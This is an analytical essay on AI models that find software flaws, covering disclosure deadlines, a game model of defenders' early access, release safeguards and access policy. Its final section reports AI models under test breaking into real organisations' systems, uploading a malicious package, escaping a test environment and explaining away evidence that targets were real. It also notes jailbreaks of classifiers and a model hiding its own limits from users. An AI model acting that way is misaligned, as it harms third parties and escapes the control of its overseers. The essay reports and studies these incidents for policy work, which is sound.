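Attackers with an equally capable model do not succeed immediately, because they still have to choose targets, get past other defences and make use of the access. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that the Firefox attack works only if victims visit the attacker's website. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had matched it and little had changed. After the wave of serious flaws disclosed in October, including PHP2Shell, Lambert largely kept to that view but was "nervous about it".

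GLM-5.3 was a doubtful test of the argument because it may not have reached Mythos Preview's level. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, but its parameters had been public for only about five weeks when AISI published its results, and victims often take longer than that to discover a break-in.

Open-weight models also help defenders who never had early access. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the company's requests for help with the investigation. Aspen Digital reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. For a volunteer maintainer outside Project Glasswing, the release of a strong open-weight model may be the first chance to search a program as thoroughly as an attacker could. But attackers would get the model at the same time, leaving no time to get patches installed first.

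## How long should defenders have a model to themselves?

The case for giving defenders the model first is stronger than the case for any particular number of weeks. Nobody can yet calculate the best length of a head start very precisely. Landolt and colleagues put it at 12 weeks when a defender has one flaw to fix and 24 weeks when there are two, but both figures depend on estimated success rates and on a cost of delay that the researchers chose.

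### How long to keep a flaw secret

Security researchers have long faced a similar choice when they find a flaw in another company's software. Publishing it at once tells attackers about it before a patch exists, but keeping it secret leaves the vendor little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a process in which a coordinator such as CERT/CC first sets a protected period, and the vendor then chooses when to release its patch.

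The vendor pays for the patch, but its customers suffer most of the damage from break-ins, so without outside pressure the vendor will tend to take longer to release the patch than is best overall. The best deadline therefore lies between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy, long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry.

Suppose a secret flaw costs customers an average of $1,000 a day, because an attacker may already know about it, and a public flaw without a patch costs them $50,000 a day. Nine vendors in ten need 60 days to write a patch, and the tenth needs 85. All of them use whatever extra time the deadline allows, and without a deadline they take 200 days. The last column uses the same assumptions, except that a secret flaw costs $10,000 a day, as it might if attackers became ten times as likely to find it.

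| Deadline | Average loss at $1,000 a day | Average loss at $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate disclosure | $3.13 million | $3.13 million |
| 30 days | $1.66 million | $1.93 million |
| 60 days | $185,000 | $725,000 |
| 90 days | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| None | $200,000 | $2 million |

At the lower cost, a 90-day deadline is best because even the slow vendor can meet it. At the higher cost, 60 days is better, even though the slow vendor misses the deadline. A 30-day deadline does badly in both columns because no vendor can meet it. It would be the best of the five if AI tools let every vendor write a patch within 30 days.

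### The 90-day custom

The 90-day disclosure deadline developed through practice. Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day deadline to the rest of the company's security research. At the time, Yahoo also allowed 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative allowed 120. Google argued that attackers invest far more than defenders in looking for flaws, so the most advanced attackers often already know about a flaw when a defender finds it.

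Before setting deadlines, Google's researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors decide how quickly to fix flaws. According to Google Project Zero, many fixes took over six months during that period, and some never came. With deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws in time, and one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. These figures lack a comparison group, so other changes may have helped.

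Vendors seem to use the time they get. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which sets a 120-day limit. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. One would expect this if many vendors work towards the deadline, although some may need that long.

In November 2026, both Google and Anthropic decided that 90 days had become too long to wait between reporting a flaw and publishing it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that Google's Project Zero would publish each flaw a fixed time after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The wait is 90 days at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Under its old *90+30 policy*, the team waited 30 days after a patch before publishing the details.

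| Patch released | Details public under the old rule | With 90 days | With 60 days | With 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

At first, if a vendor patches on day 20, its users get 70 days to install the patch before the details come out, up from 30. A slow vendor's users get less time. With a 60-day deadline, the details of the last flaw come out 23 days before its patch.

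Project Zero no longer waits after a patch to publish a flaw's details, because it no longer expects the delay to keep them from attackers. According to Silvanovich, it is reasonable, though not perfectly accurate, to say that attackers now have an exploit the day a patch comes out. The team also finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, so it wants a rule that needs no negotiation.

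Anthropic is shortening its deadline faster but will still wait after a patch before publishing details. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, and cuts the wait after a patch from 45 days to 30. Anthropic says its old window assumed that two people would rarely find the same flaw, but that it now sees this happen more often. Keeping some wait seems sensible because, although a capable attacker with an AI agent can work from the patch, published details also help attackers who would not otherwise have bothered.

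A deadline can speed up a repair only if the vendor has capacity to spare. Mozilla can assign more developers, but radare2 has only one maintainer. According to *SoK*, outside maintainers fixed only 5–26% of the reports that researchers sent them in bulk, and the share was already that low before language models. For these projects, a shorter deadline may mostly lead to more flaws being published without patches. Anthropic promises to agree a pace with maintainers before sending many reports, to include a patch where it can, and not to apply its 90-day deadline to AI findings that no person has reviewed. For serious flaws already past that deadline, it will give maintainers 30 more days before publishing.

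OpenAI has not set a fixed period. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes its plan for flaws that affect many products, which brings in distributors, hosting companies and governments in stages before the patch comes out. The participants would revise the timetable if the flaw leaked or attacks began. This lets more firms prepare, but it also means more people know about the flaw before it is patched. Project Zero normally refuses requests to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks and slow down patches.

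### When secrecy protects users

The deadline debate takes for granted that finding and publishing flaws is worthwhile. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted it. Publication leads to attacks on everyone who has not installed the patch, whereas a flaw that nobody else ever finds does no harm. In Rescorla's analysis, a finder who wants to reduce break-ins should disclose a flaw only if

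p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public.

Here p is the chance that an attacker will find the flaw if the finder stays silent. C_public is the damage after publication, and C_private is the extra damage while a few attackers exploit the flaw in secret. If publication would cause $10 million of damage and secret attacks would add $2 million, p has to exceed 10/12, or 83%, for publishing to do less expected damage than staying silent. RAND put the chance of public rediscovery at about 5.7% a year. With p that low, the secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as the public ones.

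Rescorla also looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. In data on 1,391 flaws up to May 2003, discoveries clearly declined only among flaws introduced in 1999. Discovery rates for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, showed no reliable decline. Rescorla's fitted curve implies about a 22% chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year and 6% within 90 days, and Rescorla considered even these figures too high.

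Staying silent about flaws can be the better choice even if every flaw eventually becomes known, because damage years from now counts for less than damage today. Rescorla calculates that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is better only if secret exploitation raises the total damage by at least 12%. At a discount rate of 12%, the threshold is 52%. Secret exploitation raises the damage by 20% in the example, so disclosure is better at the lower rate and silence is better at the higher one.

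The analysis depends heavily on finders choosing flaws more or less at random. On the Bugtraq mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected to inferring a very low p from the large number of bugs and the small number discovered. Thor Lancelot Simon had written on another list that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) answered that the question was open and needed more study.

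AI makes the objection stronger. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker finds 50 of them. If the attacker finds them at random, the chance that a particular flaw is among them is 5%. But if the attacker and defender use similar models, which find the same easy flaws first, the chance that the attacker's 50 include a particular easy flaw could be close to 100%. Anthropic's report of more frequent rediscovery and the PHP flaw that Calif and Wiz found separately both suggest such overlap, though neither gives a rate for the formula.

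Secrecy thus protects users best when attackers are unlikely to find the flaw, nobody is exploiting it yet, and owners would install a patch slowly. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) analyzes disclosure mathematically and finds that it can be the best policy only if attackers can search for zero-days with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, publication reveals flaws that attackers could not otherwise find.

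Rescorla noted that a vendor of closed software might avoid the dilemma by hiding a fix in a routine update, but that open-source projects generally cannot. AI weakens this option too, because it makes it easier for attackers to compare versions. Even a hint that a flaw exists may now be enough for attackers to find it. Project Zero had argued that announcing it had reported a flaw gives attackers nothing of practical use, and in 2025 it began making such announcements within a week of the report. A year later, Madhavapeddy's agents found an exploit from little more than a rumour.

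Other developers tend to match a new AI capability within months, so its developer cannot realistically keep it secret permanently. The developer can at most decide who gets it first and how long they have it before others do.

### A game with a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues analyse this decision as a game, in which each player's results depend on the others' choices. The laboratory first announces a window, W, which is the number of weeks that only the defender will have its new model. One defender and one attacker then work on the same few flaws for 48 weekly rounds. Both get the model immediately if W is zero, and neither gets it under an embargo.

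In each weekly round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then strike in every remaining round. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also skip the search and try to use the patch to write an exploit. Shipping always succeeds. Every other preparatory step succeeds with a probability that depends on the side's AI model, and a side that fails can try again in the next round.

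A strike does one unit of damage if no machine has the patch. After the defender ships the patch, the share of machines that have it rises by about 11 percentage points a week. A strike therefore does about 0.67 units of damage three weeks after the patch ships, and none after nine weeks.

The laboratory chooses W, the number of weeks it withholds the model from the attacker, to minimize the sum of the expected damage, a small penalty for each step the defender takes, and 0.05 units for each week of withholding. The calculation assumes that both sides respond to W as well as they can.

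### The race from flaw to patch

The success rates per round for the last two AI models in the study are:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability κ in each round takes 1/κ rounds on average. Adding these up gives the average length of the race for a single flaw, with one extra round for the defender to ship:

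- Attacker with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds
- Defender with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds
- Attacker with Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit on average about three weeks before the defender ships a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch comes a week and a half before the exploit on average. The same rates give the probability that the patch comes first, which is more informative than the averages because luck can make either side much slower.

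| Who has Mythos Preview | Average rounds to an exploit | Average rounds to a patch | Chance that the patch ships before the exploit is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.1 | 10.2 | 25% |
| Neither | 11.7 | 13.2 | 38% |
| Defender only | 11.7 | 10.2 | 49% |

The head start nearly doubles the defender's chance of winning the race, but only to about even. With these rates, the defender does better when neither side has Mythos Preview than when both do, because the model saves the attacker 4.6 rounds and the defender only 3.0.

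The window also helps defenders after the patch ships. An attacker with Opus 4.6 needs an average of 5.9 rounds to turn the patch into an exploit, and by then about 65% of machines are patched. An attacker with Mythos Preview needs 3.4 rounds, when only about 38% are patched.

### Twelve weeks or twenty-four

Landolt and colleagues first compare models when attackers and defenders always have the same one. Moving both sides from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changes the defender's total loss, which falls from 13.79 units to 13.22.

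They then tested how uncertainty in the success rates changes the best window. For each new model, they drew 150 sets of rates around their estimates and solved the one-flaw version of the game. The third column below shows the average rates, added up as before.

| New model | Draws in which early access is best | Defender's average time to a patch | Median best window | Fewer attacks than with public release |
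|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87% | 21 weeks | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 15 weeks | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 13 weeks | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95% | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 23% |

The best period of exclusive access is usually a little longer than the defender needs to ship a patch, so better defensive tools shorten it. Opus 4.6 is an exception, probably because it was only a small improvement on Opus 4.5, so keeping it from the attacker achieved less.

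The 24-week result for Mythos Preview comes from a separate calculation that models two software flaws. The defender can attempt only one step a week, so patching both flaws, one after the other, takes about 20 weeks on average. The attacker needs only one of them to do damage. Compared with public release, a 24-week window reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and the defender's loss by 3.48 units.

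The benefit levels off. If the attacker had to use Opus 4.6 for all 48 weeks, the loss would fall by 3.75 units, and the first 24 weeks provide about 93% of that reduction. The laboratory gives up 1.2 units by withholding the model for 24 weeks. Withholding it for another 24 weeks would mean giving up 1.2 more to reduce the loss by only 0.27.

### How far to trust the numbers

Part of the result follows from the rules. With early access, the defender gets the same new model as with public release, but the attacker has to use a weaker one for W weeks. A longer window therefore can't make the defender worse off, and only the cost of delay can make public release the better choice. The 80–95% figure is how often the benefit exceeds the cost that Landolt and colleagues chose, not the probability that early access works in the real world. The finding that early access beats an embargo is more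 informative, since an embargo also slows the defender.

The best length depends largely on the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues looked for the range of weekly costs in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, and picked 0.05 from it. At 0.01 a week, 48 weeks would be slightly better than 24. At 0.2, a 24-week delay would cost 4.8 units and save 3.48, so releasing the model to everyone immediately would be better, although a shorter window might still be worthwhile. If one strike against unpatched machines did $100 million of damage, 0.05 would mean $5 million a week, and a developer could easily lose more than that in sales. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's private costs may lead it to choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

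The success rates are estimates too. Five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, produced them from benchmark scores and other published evidence. The experts had different roles, such as malware specialist and compliance officer, but they could all make the same mistakes. The 150 draws reflect only how much the five disagreed, so they wouldn't reveal a shared error, such as misjudging how a benchmark score translates into a week's work.

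A defender with Mythos Preview takes an average of 6.9 rounds, or about 49 days, to write, test and ship a patch. This is close to the real repair time for Google's Chrome, which took a median of 36–45 days to fix outside reports in 2026, according to *SoK*. But the vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's data took 96–119 days, or 14–17 rounds. With three more rounds to find the flaw, such a vendor needs 17–20 rounds and loses the average race even to an attacker with Opus 4.6. Early access shortens the attacker's lead from 10–13 weeks to 5–9 but doesn't eliminate it.

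The game also has owners install patches too quickly. Its nine weeks come from Edgescan's mean repair time of 63 days for software firms. But if owners install a patch at an even pace over 63 days, the mean is only about 32 days. For the mean to be 63 days, installation would have to take 126 days. Even that leaves out the flaws that owners never fix. At the pace in Moody's data, 61% of machines would still lack the patch after 63 days, while in the game every machine has it by then.

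The assumed time for the attacker to turn a patch into an exploit looks out of date. It averages more than three weeks even with Mythos Preview, whereas Silvanovich now assumes almost no time. If a defender ships a patch first and the attacker works only from that patch, the attacker can do about 0.3 units of damage before every machine has the patch when the exploit takes six weeks to build, and 3.1 units when it takes one week.

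Landolt and colleagues found that the rate at which attackers turn patches into exploits affected their results less than any other rate, because attackers can usually write an exploit about as quickly from a vulnerability they discover independently. That would no longer hold if writing one from a patch became almost instant. In their game, attackers also rely more on patches when installation is slow, as it is in practice.

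Other simplifications favour the defender less. Landolt and colleagues let the attacker strike every week at no cost, which exaggerates the harm. But they also let the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can.

The number of flaws is a larger problem. The best window doubles from 12 weeks to 24 when a second flaw appears, but Project Glasswing's partners faced thousands. If every flaw added 12 weeks, a maintainer with ten would need more than two years. But real organisations can work on many flaws at once, and some of the partners have large security teams. A single average defender cannot represent both Microsoft and a volunteer, so 24 weeks could be more than Microsoft needs and far too short for the volunteer.

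The result that holds up best is that the speed at which defenders wrote and tested patches affected damage more than any of the attacker's rates did. Repair was also the bottleneck in Project Glasswing. A developer that wants defenders to gain more from a fixed window should therefore help them write and test patches, as well as find flaws.

### Comparing 168 days with the measured lag

A 168-day window starting with the announcement of Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 would have ended on 22 September. The measured lag of open-weight models is four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days, so the window would fit within the longer lag but exceed the shorter one by about seven weeks. It would have closed 43 days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which fell on day 211. A 12-week window would have ended on 30 June, well within either lag.

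The game has no rival laboratories, leaks or stolen models, and its attacker stays at the level of Opus 4.6 until the window closes, whereas real attackers improve in the meantime. About three months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI caught up on one of AISI's simulated networks. After that, withholding Mythos Preview mainly delayed people who would not try to get around OpenAI's safeguards. The defenders' head start therefore depends on what other laboratories release as well as on how long one laboratory withholds its model.

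Commey's model allows for this, since defenders must have their protection in place before both the public release and the attacker's substitute. If the defender's and the attacker's waiting times both follow the usual formula for random arrivals, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the defender's daily rate of getting protection in place, λ is the attacker's daily rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in days. The averages in this table are invented, though not far from the figures for patching and for open-weight models.

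| Average time for the defender | Average time for the attacker | Window | Chance that the defender is protected in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 210 days | 84 days | 42% |
| 120 days | 210 days | 168 days | 57% |
| 120 days | 210 days | 336 days | 63% |
| 120 days | 120 days | 168 days | 47% |
| 60 days | 210 days | 168 days | 76% |

Doubling the window from 84 days to 168 adds 15 percentage points, but doubling it again adds only six, because by then many attackers have found a substitute. Halving the time the defender takes adds 19 points without delaying the public release further. Commey also leaves out leaks, which would lower all of these figures.

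The evidence therefore supports a window of a few months better than one of a few weeks or a year. Twelve weeks is a reasonable minimum for vendors about as quick as Chrome. Attackers are likely to catch up before slower vendors finish patching, so a developer that waits for every patch could wait indefinitely without protecting the last users.

The timing of patches within the window also matters. At the pace Moody's measured, a patch released on day 60 will have reached about 58% of defenders by day 168, but one released on day 140 will have reached only 20%. The shorter disclosure deadlines could help, because a vendor that uses its full allowance can complete five rounds of repairs in 168 days with 30 days per flaw, but only one with 90.

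## Which safeguards should come before release, and which can follow?

A safeguard has to come before release if the developer cannot add it later, or if even a short time without it could do irreparable harm. Developers need to secure a model's parameters in advance, because they cannot recall a stolen copy. They also need strict limits on help with biological weapons, because a single attack could be catastrophic. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can wait until after release to correct a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests. Work on patches should start before release, but developers cannot wait until every machine has them, because some machines never will.

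### What a developer can still change

| Measure | Possible after release? | Time it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a hosted model | Yes | Hours, for Fable 5 |
| Changing a classifier on a hosted model | Yes | At most 18 days to block Amazon's jailbreak; 59 days to narrow the biology classifier |
| Adding refusals to an open-weight model | Not in copies people already have | – |
| Keeping the parameters secret | Not after a theft or an open release | – |
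| Patching flaws the model can find | Yes, but owners must install the patches | 87 days for the median exploited flaw, according to Moody's |
| Adding defences that need no patch | Yes, but this also depends on owners | No general figure |

Fixing a safeguard quickly does not undo what happened before the fix. Suppose attackers get past a classifier and write five exploits a day until the developer fixes it ten days later. They will still have all 50 exploits, and if the number of unpatched machines halves every 87 days, a quarter of those machines will still be vulnerable after 174 days.

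Open-weight models don't allow even a late correction, as Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out.

### Waiting for strong safeguards

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview. If a developer released such a model without strong enough safeguards, almost anyone could attack flawed software cheaply. On this view, a developer should not release such a model until its safeguards pass their tests.

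It is hard to decide what counts as a pass. Anthropic released Fable 5 18 days later. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published three days after the release, said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect successful ones quickly. Requiring unbreakable safeguards would thus rule out release, while competitors went ahead. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

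The standard also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero on Anthropic's proposed severity scale today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

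Anthropic's practical solution was to give Fable 5's classifiers a wide safety margin. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic can narrow the margin as the classifiers improve.

But a developer can only correct mistakes it hears about, and users can't report a wrongly blocked request if they don't know it was blocked. At launch, Fable 5 also limited its help with building advanced language models without telling users when it did. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an intense backlash, which arose partly because hidden limits made the model's answers hard to trust. A day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible, and it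 later apologised.

### Giving defenders the model first

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) returns to "differential access", which the pair proposed in a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Differential access means shaping who can use a model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, control access to riskier ones and give the most dangerous only to a few defenders. The 2025 report suggested small coalitions with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Project Glasswing.

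The argument for restricting the model is that AI could find flaws faster than people can write, test and install patches, much as Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals because patients arrived faster than staff could treat them. Restricting the model slows the discovery of flaws and gives the organisations behind widely used software time to repair it.

The main reply, which Ee and Kraprayoon accept, is that extra time helps only those who can use it. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective and many elderly people did not take them. When China ended its restrictions, a wave of deaths followed. Hospitals, ports and water companies could be just as unprepared when attackers get the model. Many need someone to build suitable tools and help install them. One American government programme is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch security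 flaws in hospital systems.

Unauthorised users can also gain access to a restricted model. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reports that, within days of the limited release, Anthropic was investigating a claim that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems.

A developer that releases a model to defenders first must therefore decide which defenders get it earliest. Ee and Kraprayoon would give priority to companies that protect many customers, such as cloud and security providers, and to operators of essential services such as water and power. The developer can add smaller organisations later, but they will need support as well as access.

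### Giving everyone the model

Restricting access leaves out most defenders. In June 2026, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* reported that, with a few exceptions including Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union, the rest of the world had no access to these abilities. Independent researchers and small organisations were also unlikely to get access in the first months. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that AI has not changed the basic task of finding and patching flaws, and that there are better strategies than giving some users more access than others.

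Older security tools support the case for openness. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that defenders used fuzzers more effectively than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

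However, after a fuzzer finds a crash, a person usually has to turn it into an attack. Mythos Preview can also write the exploit, which removes much of the labour that used to hold attackers back. It does less to help defenders install fixes faster, and installation is where they lose most of their time. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting advanced models may help in the short run.

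The best version of broad access therefore limits what the AI will do rather than who can use it. Everyone would get help repairing software and finding flaws in their own code, but exploit writing would stay restricted. Claude Security already offers businesses something close to this, although its lists of flaws in shared code could also help attackers.

### Preparing for the model's spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner doubts that any restriction can last. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models of the day and controlling a fixed level of ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching an older one falls quickly. If that cost halved every six months, an ability that first cost $100 million would cost about $98,000 five years later. Controls on that ability would then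 have to cover far more people and ordinary computers.

Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use it to train infrastructure operators, build defensive tools and plan how to recover from major attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling the spread of advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. The paper therefore recommends that society reduce the harm that a given amount of spread causes.

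Delaying an ability's spread or forecasting it earlier can lengthen the buffer. A forecast that comes three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as a three-month delay, without making anyone wait for the model. But until the model exists, defenders can only make preparations that don't require it.

Many useful defences meet that condition. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, detailed logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. These measures don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time. They may also stop attackers who use stolen passwords instead of software flaws.

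Aspen Digital argues that the US government has focused too much on restricting models and too little on helping infrastructure operators. A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Aspen Digital wants CISA to offer operators a catalogue of AI tools, with worked examples and training. Without that training, a small security team could receive hundreds of suspected flaws and have no way to tell which are real.

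Preparation is a weak substitute for restriction when organisations fail to carry it out. Even a single company, Equifax, missed its own deadlines for automating its patching. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little to build resilience, partly because many agencies and organisations have to cooperate to build it, whereas a restriction may need only one order. Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short and supports limited delays to lengthen it, so her approach still relies on developers holding back some models.

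Each position leads to a different rule about what has to be ready:

| Position | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards first | Classifiers and monitoring that pass demanding tests | Narrower classifiers, with fewer harmless requests blocked |
| Defenders first | Access for organisations that protect many others, and time to patch | Access for everyone else |
| Broad access | Limits on the most dangerous abilities only | More limits if misuse appears |
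| Preparation | Early warning, and defences that need no patch | Continued patching and plans for recovery |

These rules are fairly easy to combine for a hosted model. The public can get a version with strict classifiers while vetted defenders use the full model, and owners can improve their defences in the meantime. The broad-access rule fails for an open-weight model because its developer cannot add limits once misuse appears.

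### When there is no patch

These rules are easier to follow in software, where a patch can eventually remove the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 against assuming that the disclosure practices of software security would suit AI research. They argued that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. A complete remedy would require people to give up the useful habit of recognising each other by voice.

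Automatic detection is only a partial safeguard. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and a detector for fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. Still, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But each bank has to set up such checks itself, whereas one patch from Microsoft can protect all users of a program.

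Shevlane and Dafoe also concluded that published research most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A capable AI model probably enlarges that group, because it can explain the research and help with the practical steps. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judged that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant share of cases. Nobody can reverse publication, so their judgement applies more directly to open-weight models than to hosted ones.

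Biological weapons are the hardest test because an attack could kill many people before anyone developed a treatment. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but its policy also required them for any model it could not show to be well below the danger threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided to prepare the safeguards even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

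Anthropic's classifiers checked requests and answers in real time, and other systems searched for jailbreaks afterwards. When Anthropic found a jailbreak, it could generate similar ones and use them to train a better classifier. Anthropic designed the safeguards to stop long sequences of help with making a weapon, not to hide individual facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It exempted some users from these classifiers.

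A thief who copied the parameters could avoid all of this, so Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. If the parameters took up one terabyte and the limit were ten gigabytes an hour, copying them would take 100 hours, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic aimed the controls mainly at skilled non-state attackers, so they offer less assurance against a foreign intelligence service.

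Opus 4 shows that a developer can put safeguards in place before proving the danger. By 2026 the danger was clearer, because Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. In August the company narrowed the model's broad biology classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

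Such strictness is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity. Suppose a stricter classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops, and each harmless answer is worth $1. The stricter setting is worthwhile if a dangerous answer would cause more than $10,000 of damage on average. In cybersecurity, an answer with a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $20,000 break-in would cause an average of $2,000 of damage, which is below the threshold. The average is $1 million, far above the threshold, for a biology answer with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $1 trillion epidemic.

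Biology has defences outside the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, which works whichever model the attacker used. Toner's suggestions include a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring.

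Few of these could be ready within the four to seven months by which open-weight models have trailed in cyber work. A vaccine also takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. A short head start therefore helps less in biology, and more depends on the safeguards in place at release. Before publishing an open-weight model, a developer should at least test how much help it gives once someone has trained away its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

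### What a withheld model can do

A model can do damage before its developer releases it. Developers usually test hacking ability with the cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that had occurred in January.

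| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour |
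| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Each exercise asked the model to find secret information on a fictional network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions.

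At first, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to training failures. In September it revised this view. The models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

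Other tests went wrong too. The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face in July had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Aspen Digital reports that they spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

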